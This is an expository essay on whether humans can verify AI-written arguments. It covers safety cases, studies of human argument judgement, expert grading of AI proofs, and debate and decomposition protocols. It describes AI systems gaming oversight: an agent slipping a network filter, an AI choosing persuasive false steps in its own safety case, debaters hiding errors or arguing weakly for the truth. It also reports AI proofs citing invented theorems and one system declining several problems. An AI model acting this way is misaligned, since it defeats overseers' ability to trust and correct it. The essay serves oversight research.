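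The claim that a model is sound is itself a soft step, and doubt about it can account for most of the upper bound on the chance of harm. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most 1% if the model is sound, and people are 90% confident that it is. If they know nothing about what happens when the model is wrong, the best bound they can give is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. A better proof that cut the 1% to 0.01% would lower this bound only to just over 10%, while keeping the original proof and raising confidence in the model to 99% would lower it to about 2%.

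Ammann therefore proposes to monitor the system while it runs. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. The verifier may then need to prove only that this controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that nothing will ever go wrong. Monitoring can reveal that a model is wrong, but it works only if the mistake shows up in the measurements before the harm becomes irreversible. We can reasonably expect that in a chemical plant, but much less so with a persuasive message that someone has already read.

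Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time. He accepted that it would probably help with proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help with models and specifications. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, so verification now looks more feasible. But success with mathematical theorems doesn't show that AI can model the physical world. By early 2025, the British research agency ARIA was funding projects that could test the Guaranteed Safe AI approach, though one supporter of the approach acknowledged that there had been no compelling demonstration yet.

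Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology needed for some of these proposals is far beyond current science. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that hers at least makes people write them down.

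### Which parts of a safety case need a reader

Industries where accidents can kill people have long had to write such assumptions down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include formal proofs alongside test results and expert opinion, so it doesn't require a model of the whole world.

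Suppose a developer wants to train an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, and has to argue that the agent won't break into outside computers during training. The argument might rely on these claims:

| Claim | What a program could verify | What a reader would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The network filter blocks every address that is not on an approved list | The filter's code does this, under assumptions like those for seL4 | Whether the assumptions hold |
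| This filter protects every machine in the training run | The installed copies match the verified one | Whether the list of machines is complete |
| The agent cannot use an approved address to reach others | Very little, if other companies run the services at those addresses | Whether any of the services could pass messages on |
| A monitor would catch most attempts to get round the filter | The calculations from the test results are correct | Whether the tests resemble what the agent would try |
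| The remaining risk is acceptable | The estimated risk is below a stated limit | Whether the limit and the estimate are reasonable |

The second claim illustrates a problem that Dickson raises about all such proofs. Someone who receives a proof about a machine still needs to know that the proof describes the machine they are using. Users of a chatbot can't inspect the computers that run it, so they have to trust the company or an outside inspector. Proofs of mathematical theorems don't have this problem, because anyone with a copy of the file has everything the theorem is about.

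A reader also has to consider what is missing from the table. For example, it doesn't cover an employee who copies the agent's code to a laptop. A program can check that the case deals with every hazard on a list, but people have to think of the hazards.

Developers can make a safety case less dependent on any one soft step by giving separate arguments for the same conclusion. If an argument has three independent soft steps, each with a 90% chance of holding, the whole argument has about a 73% chance of holding. With two such arguments that are independent of each other, the chance that at least one holds is about 93%. If the two share a soft step, such as the assumption that the list of machines is complete, that chance falls to about 87%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same step can never raise it above 90%.

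These figures also assume that nobody chose the soft steps for their effect on the reader. If an AI system writes its own safety case, it needs only one bad soft step to support a false conclusion, and it can try many versions of that step. The judge in the earlier example let 88% of false claims through after 20 attempts. Verifying thousands of other steps in the safety case would not lower that figure.

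## How accurately people judge arguments

These calculations assume a hypothetical judge who accepts one in ten arguments for false claims. To measure how accurately real people judge arguments, researchers need arguments whose quality they already know. Psychologists have used short logic puzzles for this, and medical journals have used papers with planted errors. In 2026, mathematicians began to grade AI-written proofs in large numbers. The results vary so much with the task and the reader that no single error rate describes human judgement.

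### When people already believe the conclusion

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One of the arguments was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true but does not follow. Suppose that expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, and that cheap cigarettes were harmless. Both premises would be true and the conclusion false. Other arguments in the study were valid but had conclusions that people found hard to believe, such as that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. Over three experiments, participants accepted these shares of the arguments:

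| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The same people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when they already believed the conclusion, but only 10% when they did not. If half of the arguments are valid, about 85% of the accepted arguments with unbelievable conclusions are valid, compared with only 56% of those with believable conclusions. Evans and colleagues also recorded participants' accounts of their reasoning. Participants who worked from the premises towards the conclusion showed much less bias, though still some.

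Later experiments have repeatedly found that people accept believable conclusions more often. Psychologists disagree about whether belief also makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that it does not, and that people are simply more willing to accept any argument, valid or invalid, when they find its conclusion believable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found no general effect of belief on this ability, though it did find an effect in some groups of people. Greater willingness to accept arguments is still a problem for anyone who relies on readers to catch bad ones, because readers will miss more of them when the conclusions are believable.

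### Choosing the better of two explanations

Most arguments that people have to judge are longer than a syllogism. The SWARM project, which studied how groups of intelligence analysts could reason better, collected 279 written explanations averaging 162 words. Teams wrote them for 17 problems, which ranged from logic questions to working out where a photograph was taken. The 218 novices whose results appear in the background section were online workers, and three of them judged each pair of explanations. The six experts had taught logic and had, or were completing, a postgraduate degree in logic or the psychology of reasoning.

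Untrained novices judged arguments almost as well as experts, who were logic teachers, when both groups rated the same problems. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022) reports how often most of the raters chose the explanation from the team whose answer was closest to the correct one. This happened 68% of the time with groups of three novices and 78% of the time with experts. But the experts judged only nine of the problems, and novices did badly on several of the others. On the nine problems that both groups judged, the figures average 75% for novices and 78% for experts. The figures given earlier, 62.2% for novices and 74.4% for experts, come from a later scoring of the same experiments, and the gap between them may overstate how much training helps.

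| Problem | Teams' answers that were correct | Novices chose the more accurate team | Experts chose the more accurate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a visual pattern | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| Criticise an argument | 78% | 95% | 93% |
| Identify an object | 75% | 64% | 85% |
| Locate a photograph | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Update a probability | 7% | 55% | 45% |

In the last problem, teams had to work out the chance that a person with no flying licence, drawn at random from two groups of equal size, belonged to group A. In group A, 20% of people have a licence, and in group B, 60% do, so the chance is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. Few teams found this answer, and the experts did no better than chance at choosing between the teams' explanations. Some hard problems are easier to judge. Only 17% of teams found the source of a mystery text, but novices chose the more accurate team 77% of the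 time. People can often recognise an answer they could not have found, for example when a street view link confirms where a photograph was taken.

Raters agreed more often than their accuracy would predict. Two novices who were each right 62.2% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on about 53% of pairs. According to Marcoci and colleagues, novices agreed on 71%. The same calculation for experts gives 62%, but they agreed on 81%. Part of the difference may come from pairs in which both answers were equally accurate but one team had reasoned better, and part may come from shared tastes. Both groups preferred explanations from teams of 21 to those from teams of five more than 80% of the time, so they responded to team size, or to something that goes with it, more consistently than to accuracy. If readers share a taste for a certain kind of explanation, their agreement is weak evidence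 that the explanation is right.

### Why mathematicians split over a short proof

Experts should find a proof in elementary calculus easier to judge. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x, plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating powers of x fails for 1/x because it would require dividing by zero, so the argument applies the rule to exponents close to −1 and lets the exponent approach −1. This involves taking a limit inside an integral, and the argument doesn't show that this step is allowed.

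Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians called the proof valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When Inglis and colleagues pointed out an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most of those who had accepted the proof did not change their minds, which suggests that they had not simply missed the gap. The researchers conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

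This fits poorly with Hamami's account of rigour, which allows gaps that trained readers can fill. The theorem is true and a trained reader can fill the gap, so the mathematicians disagreed about how much of the work the author should have done. We can't tell from the experiment how many of them were wrong, because there was no agreed answer. It does show that a study that takes one expert's verdict as ground truth might have reached a different result with another expert.

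### Errors that reviewers miss

In a 1998 study in *JAMA*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn avoided this difficulty by adding eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sending it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the weaknesses on average. Some reviewers didn't know who had written the paper and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition affected how many weaknesses they found.

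*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Each reviewer received up to three papers, one after another, and each paper contained nine major planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing each error, together they would miss about 36% of the errors. In practice they would probably miss more, because some errors were much easier to find than others, so the reviewers would tend to find the same ones.

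These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. The error found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, but fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did, and their mistakes would have let a flawed paper be published.

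In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending a sample of submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process (summarised in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

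The two figures are consistent because the conference rejects most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of the same 100 papers, and they both accept 12 of them. Each has accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, so they disagree about 24. Committees picking at random would have about 6 in common and disagree about 36. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

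The committees' disagreement doesn't show which of them was right. Reviewers also judge more than correctness, so two of them can agree that a paper contains no errors and still disagree about whether it is interesting. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers seven years later and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

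Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many AI-written papers and reporting only the acceptances.

### Experts on AI-written proofs

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results that mathematicians have proved but not published. The paper *First Proof* (2026) describes the first batch of ten questions. The organisers posted encrypted answers before anyone attempted the questions, but did not formally grade the attempts. Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers, experts began to question proofs that had initially looked credible.

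One of those proofs came from OpenAI, which writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it initially believed its model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct. It changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof, but still thought that at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Google's system appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one. Howlett adds that AI systems sometimes overstate known results they cite, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

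The organisers graded the second batch much more carefully. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how 30 specialists assessed 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then combined their reports into one verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
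| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Experts could easily correct any errors | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The organisers separated minor errors from major ones by asking each referee whether they would trust another expert to fix the problem without checking the correction. They also told referees not to mark a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however badly written it was. This rule kept disagreements about presentation, and to some extent about standards, from affecting whether a proof passed. Referees still sometimes disagreed. They debated whether a gap in one solution to problem 8 called for major revisions or rejection, and spent a long time trying to fill it themselves.

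Many of the errors would have been hard to find by following the steps alone. One solution to problem 4 relied on a theorem attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. A solution to problem 5 used a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning with a negligible set of exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate. In problem 10, one system invented a definition and cited a paper that was older than the concept.

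Referees also reported that AI solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. An expert who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to that part of the proof. Several referees compared the AI solutions with the human solution, which wouldn't exist for an open problem, so they knew how at least one correct proof had dealt with the difficulty.

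In October 2026 the organisers published the results of a third batch, in which 30 reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. A submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Anthropic's Siege declined to answer five problems and solved three of the others. Wrong answers could now lose points.

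First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition, although nine of its ten were correct. The reviewers evidently did not treat bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics. It would be more useful to know whether good writing can lead them to accept a wrong proof. The scores can't show this, because First Proof would have recorded a flawed proof as correct if it misled every reviewer who read it.

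### Authors who judge AI attempts at their own questions

Outside mathematics, experts often have no proof to check. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. For each, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's attempt from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The two attempts received a 2 and a 1, and the graders rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

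Some of the graders' criticisms concern logic. In one paper, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap", and any careful reader could confirm that the conclusion doesn't follow. Other criticisms depend more on experience. David Africa, who graded the other paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre", and a reader from another field would have to take his word for it.

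The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they knew far more than an ordinary reviewer. But they also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that the study has no objective ground truth. The study also includes no good papers, so it can't show whether the reviewers were discerning or would reject any paper. Kirgis and colleagues note this about the AI reviewers that the agents consulted, but it also applies to the human graders, who rejected both papers.

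### What helps people judge well

Short steps make an argument easier to judge if readers look at them. Syllogisms are very short, but people still accepted 71% of the invalid ones with believable conclusions. This bias was smallest among people who reasoned forwards from the premises. One referee said that an AI solution in the second batch of First Proof was not well written, but all three referees confirmed that it was complete, and one remarked that checking any claim took no more than "a bit of looking back in the text". When a solution instead justifies its central claim with a phrase such as "standard arguments", the reader has to construct the missing steps before judging them.

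Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than general skill in reasoning. SWARM's logic teachers barely beat a majority of novices on the same problems, whereas First Proof's referees caught invented theorems and definitions because they knew the literature. But an expert who is sure that a conjecture is true may judge a proof of it less strictly, as people did with arguments for conclusions they already believed.

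More time helps people judge arguments when they use it to check. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people who had to judge syllogisms within ten seconds relied more on belief and less on logic than people with no time limit. In the SWARM experiments, novices took about nine seconds for a typical comparison, and their quicker judgements were slightly more accurate, probably because easy comparisons take less time. NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line, so they miss some errors because of their instructions, not because they lack ability.

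Older evidence suggests that having a stake in the conclusion biases people's judgement. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. Reviewers judged the paper more harshly when its results contradicted their own views. Hiding the authors' names, as journals often do, doesn't remove this bias, because reviewers can still see the results. OpenAI's early confidence in its proof for problem 2 fits this pattern, but we can't tell from one case whether the company's interest in the result caused the mistake.

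### Where the right answers came from

The studies differ in what they counted as the right answer, and two of them had no right answer at all:

| Study | What counted as right | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Whether the conclusion follows | Rules of logic, which a program can apply |
| SWARM | Which team's answer was more accurate | Published test answers and problems with known solutions |
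| Inglis and colleagues | Nothing, since the study recorded disagreement | Not applicable |
| Godlee and Schroter | The planted errors | The researchers who planted them |
| NeurIPS | Nothing, since each committee was compared with the other | Not applicable |
| First Proof, second and third batches | The referees' verdicts | The referees, who could draw on human solutions |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors' grades | The authors |

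Only the syllogisms had a standard of correctness that a program could have supplied. SWARM's standard was nearly as reliable, but it applied only to the answers, not to the reasoning behind them. First Proof and the study by Kirgis and colleagues used experts' judgements to evaluate AI systems, so neither could also measure how accurate the experts were. A single referee had reviewed the human solutions in the second batch before the test.

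Planted errors are useful because the researchers know about them without having to find them. Someone still has to judge that each change is an error, but this is much easier for the person who made the change than for a reader who doesn't know where to look. The original paper may also contain errors, so a reviewer's complaint about an unaltered passage may be correct.

### How to measure experts on AI-written arguments

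No study described here reports how often experts accept flawed AI-written proofs. To measure this, researchers could collect AI-written proofs in ordinary prose whose steps people have also formalised in Lean, then ask an AI system to insert one fatal error into some of them and make it as hard to notice as possible. If the error made a lemma false, Lean could check a proof that the lemma was false, which would confirm the error without relying on the experts being tested.

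The experts would read a mixture of sound and flawed proofs without knowing how many were flawed or having a human solution for comparison. Researchers would report separately what share of the sound proofs and what share of the flawed proofs the experts accepted. They could also give some experts a flawed proof chosen at random and others the most convincing of 20 attempts, to measure how much selection raises the false acceptance rate. They could vary the time allowed and how far the proofs are from each expert's field to test the conditions that seem to help.

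Such a study would have to be large. If experts accepted none of 60 independent flawed proofs, we could be 95% confident that their false acceptance rate was below about 5%. To show that it was below 1%, they would have to reject about 300 in a row. First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions, so grading 300 proofs would take far more expert time than any batch so far.

It would be easier to start with the proofs OpenAI released in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 14 of them had needed repairs within four days, in addition to the three that were withdrawn. Experts who hadn't followed the corrections could read the original versions, mixed with proofs that have survived scrutiny. They could also record their verdicts on the manuscripts that have no Lean proof before anyone tries to formalise them. If Lean later accepted a proof that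 one of the theorems was false, every expert who had accepted that manuscript would definitely have been wrong. A successful formalisation would be less informative, because it could prove the theorem by a different route and leave any flaw in the original argument undiscovered.

Researchers could plant errors in AI-written papers on medicine or machine learning, as Godlee and Schroter did with human-written papers. For example, they could change how a program handles its data and see whether reviewers notice. Planting a bad choice of research question or experiment would be much harder, because experts may disagree about whether the choice was bad.

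## Whether debate and decomposition make human judgement more accurate

Few people could referee a long AI-written proof, but many more could check whether a cited paper contains the theorem the proof takes from it. Supporters of debate and decomposition rely on this difference. They accept that people misjudge long arguments, but say this need not matter if a procedure can reduce a long argument to the short questions its conclusion depends on, and if people can answer those questions correctly.

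### How a debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails.

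Suppose one system, the claimant, gives the total of eight invoices as £330, when the true total is £310. The judge has no time to add them up. Under the rules, the claimant must split any disputed total into two parts that add up to it, and the challenger picks the part to dispute next.

| Round | The claimant's figures | True figures | The challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4: £140; invoices 5–8: £190 | £140; £170 | Invoices 5–8 |
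| 2 | Invoices 5–6: £120; invoices 7–8: £70 | £100; £70 | Invoices 5–6 |
| 3 | Invoice 5: £30; invoice 6: £90 | £30; £70 | Invoice 6 |

The judge opens invoice 6, reads £70 and rules against the claimant. Since the two parts must add up to the disputed total, at least one part of a false total must also be false. An honest claimant would have given true figures throughout, and the challenger would have found no errors. Checking a total for a million invoices would take only 20 rounds, and the judge would check 20 short sums and read one invoice.

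The same approach could have helped the reader who accepted invented statistics about academic publishing. An opponent who knew the passage could have asked which line contained the figures, and the reader would have needed to check only that line.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved how much a limited judge could decide this way. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts ten moves, with 20 options at each move. There are about 10 trillion possible games, and a complete written argument would need an answer to everything the second player might do. In a debate, each system plays one side, and the judge watches a single game to see who wins. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater on that side will do so.

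In general, a judge whose computing time grows only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the length of the question can decide questions in the class NP by checking one argument. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

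Perfect play is a strong assumption, because finding the winning move may take more computing power than anyone has. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras weakened this assumption by designing debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. The proofs also assume that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2018 proposal that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

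"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with a program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but a debater arguing in words can invent a statistic.

### Errors that neither side can find

The challenger in the invoice example knew every true subtotal. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the challenger knows that a conclusion is false but can't locate the mistake.

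Suppose the claimant says that a certain 600-digit number is prime because no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one number in that range divides it. The challenger can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number. The claimant splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. The challenger knows that this is false of one half but has to guess which. The claimant then splits the chosen half in the same way, and so on until one candidate is left after about 1,000 rounds. The challenger's chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the judge almost certainly divides by the wrong candidate, finds a remainder and rules for the claimant.

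Here the challenger could have won by explaining the quick test, but other questions may have no such test. Changing the judge's rule doesn't help either, because a judge who trusts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept falsehoods like this one, while distrusting such arguments means also rejecting long ones that are sound.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the challenger doesn't have to find the error. They call the two systems the prover and the estimator:

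1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until a person can judge what is left.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing the divisor. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it can't reliably say which estimate is too high. But the estimates already imply that the original claim is false.

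Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a dishonest prover has no winning strategy against an estimator with similar computing power. An honest prover can win if its argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. If an argument needs 1,000 smaller claims all to be true, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% probability and treats them as independent, the calculated chance that all are true is only 37%. An honest prover would have to show that each probability should have been almost 100%, and a person's verdicts could hardly establish such a small difference. The procedure would then fail to confirm a true claim, without endorsing a false one.

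Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this way, but a proof checker can check those. Nobody has shown how often claims about medicine or AI safety have stable arguments. The proof also assumes that training leads both systems to debate well and that people judge the last, smallest claims correctly. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that shows systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

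### Argument networks and the wiggle room test

Some defenders of human judgement have proposed a different procedure, in which nobody has to follow a whole debate. An AI system writes its argument as a network of small nodes. Each node contains either an assumption or one step of reasoning, along with everything that step relies on. The conclusion of one node can serve as an assumption in another. For example, a proof that there is always a larger prime might include a node stating that if a number is one more than the product of all the primes up to 13, dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. A reviewer can judge that step without knowing what the proof is about. This could reduce the bias towards believable conclusions, because reviewers would often not know which conclusion a step supported.

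Reviewers would see only a few of the nodes. For the rest, software would predict what various people would say if they reviewed the node carefully. It would predict whether they agree with the step, how confident they are, and how they would answer questions about the step's form, such as whether it relies on an unlisted assumption. Researchers could test the software by showing some nodes to real people.

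A program called a score function then turns these predictions into one score for the whole network. It could give more weight to people who are hard to fool, permit only a few patterns of argument, and mark down long chains of reasoning that depend on a single path.

To test the score function, researchers ask AI systems to build the highest-scoring network they can for a claim, and then the highest-scoring network they can against it. If both score highly, the score function has what its proposers call "wiggle room", and a high score is not good evidence of truth. The proposers would look for score functions that have little wiggle room but still allow high-scoring arguments on a wide range of questions.

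This test works even if nobody knows which claims are true. If an AI system picked the most persuasive of 20 arguments for a claim and the most persuasive of 20 for its negation, the judge from the earlier example would accept both claims about 88% of the time, which would expose the problem. In general, the share of contradictory pairs in which a judge accepts both claims can't be higher than the judge's false acceptance rate. It can be much lower, because the test misses every case in which the judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

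Critics worry that writing the score function, a program that separates good arguments from bad ones, is most of the problem. A score function could also pass the test of never supporting both sides by simply favouring certain conclusions, for example by giving high scores only to arguments that the Earth is flat.

The proposers agree that consistency doesn't guarantee truth, so they restrict what a score function can do. Its code must be short, it can use only a limited number of general questions about nodes, and no part of it may have access to the conclusion that the network as a whole supports. These rules leave little room to favour particular conclusions. The proposers would then repeat the test one level up, by looking for two permitted score functions that each have little wiggle room but support opposite conclusions. Finding such a pair would show that the rules were too loose.

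This answers the worry about hidden favouritism well, but it doesn't deal with errors that people share. If nearly everyone finds the same false assumption obvious, every permitted score function may support it, and then neither version of the test will reveal a contradiction. The tests also depend on AI systems trying equally hard on both sides, and a system could protect a falsehood by arguing badly for the truth. The proposal doesn't solve that problem. The method is meant for future systems with superhuman abilities, and nobody has reported building one of these networks.

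### Judges who see one step each

Ought, a research organisation, tested a simpler kind of decomposition in 2020. Experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. They supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Participants who hadn't read the review each judged a single step. If their combined judgement was that any step was unlikely to be valid, the whole claim counted as false.

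Ought collected 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, 24 of them true. Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance. The table shows the results when Ought chose the cut-off values that worked best for each kind of argument, after seeing the data:

| What the argument contained | Correct verdicts | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
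| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

With the most detailed arguments, the procedure accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Under a more ordinary rule that Ought also tried, 59% of verdicts were correct and about a third of the false claims were accepted. Participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

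Many of the failures came from evidence that wouldn't fit into a small piece. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Other parts of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. In other trees, the smaller claims were all reasonable but didn't quite establish the main one, and the judges didn't notice. So even when an argument is split into smaller claims, people still have the hard job of deciding whether those claims together establish the main one.

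The ground truth was the opinion of experts who had read the whole review. Ought later concluded that three of the claims its judges had accepted, and that were counted as false, were not clearly false, so the experts may have made some of the errors.

### Debates about texts the judge cannot see

Early experiments on debate used multiple-choice questions about long passages, with answer keys written by people who had read the passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people limited time with a passage and showed some of them arguments for the right answer and for a wrong one. The arguments did not make people more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments.

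Akbir Khan and colleagues got a very different result in a 2024 study where the judges couldn't see the passage at all and the debaters were language models that could quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Judges also became more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. Selection helps both sides in a debate, but here it helped the side arguing for the correct answer more. That is encouraging, since selecting arguments from one side had made the hypothetical judge's acceptance almost worthless.

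However, a program marked which quotations appeared in the passage, so judges had a reliable check on part of the evidence. They also lacked information more than ability, since anyone who found the right paragraph could often answer the question. A judge of a difficult proof has the whole text and still can't tell whether the proof is valid. Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied a situation closer to this in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

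### Whether debate corrects people's beliefs

Carro and colleagues, unlike Khan, hid no text from the judge in their debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns of up to 100 words each to argue for opposite statements about the same unfamiliar developments that the single advocates had discussed. The researchers wrote the statements, so they knew which was true. They chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

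Participants were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant, but participants started below the 50% that guessing would give, so the debates mainly corrected mistaken beliefs. With about 90 people in this part of the study, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 48.75% scored by those who questioned a single advocate.

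Carro and colleagues found that judges' confidence and majority votes both helped show which verdicts to trust. Of the people who read debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A supervisor who used only these confident verdicts would have to leave most questions open. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy.

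Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which might be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with much more knowledge of the topics than the human participants and were still far more accurate after the debates, so these figures don't show that people are better judges.

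When AI judges discussed their verdicts, the effect on their errors depended on whether the panel consisted of copies of one model or of different models. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer (16.5% of the time) than a wrong one (8.6%). On panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

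### A critic who may agree

In most of these experiments, researchers told each debater which side to take. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic decide whether to object. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and defence. The researchers used test cases and hidden solutions as ground truth.

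Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones:

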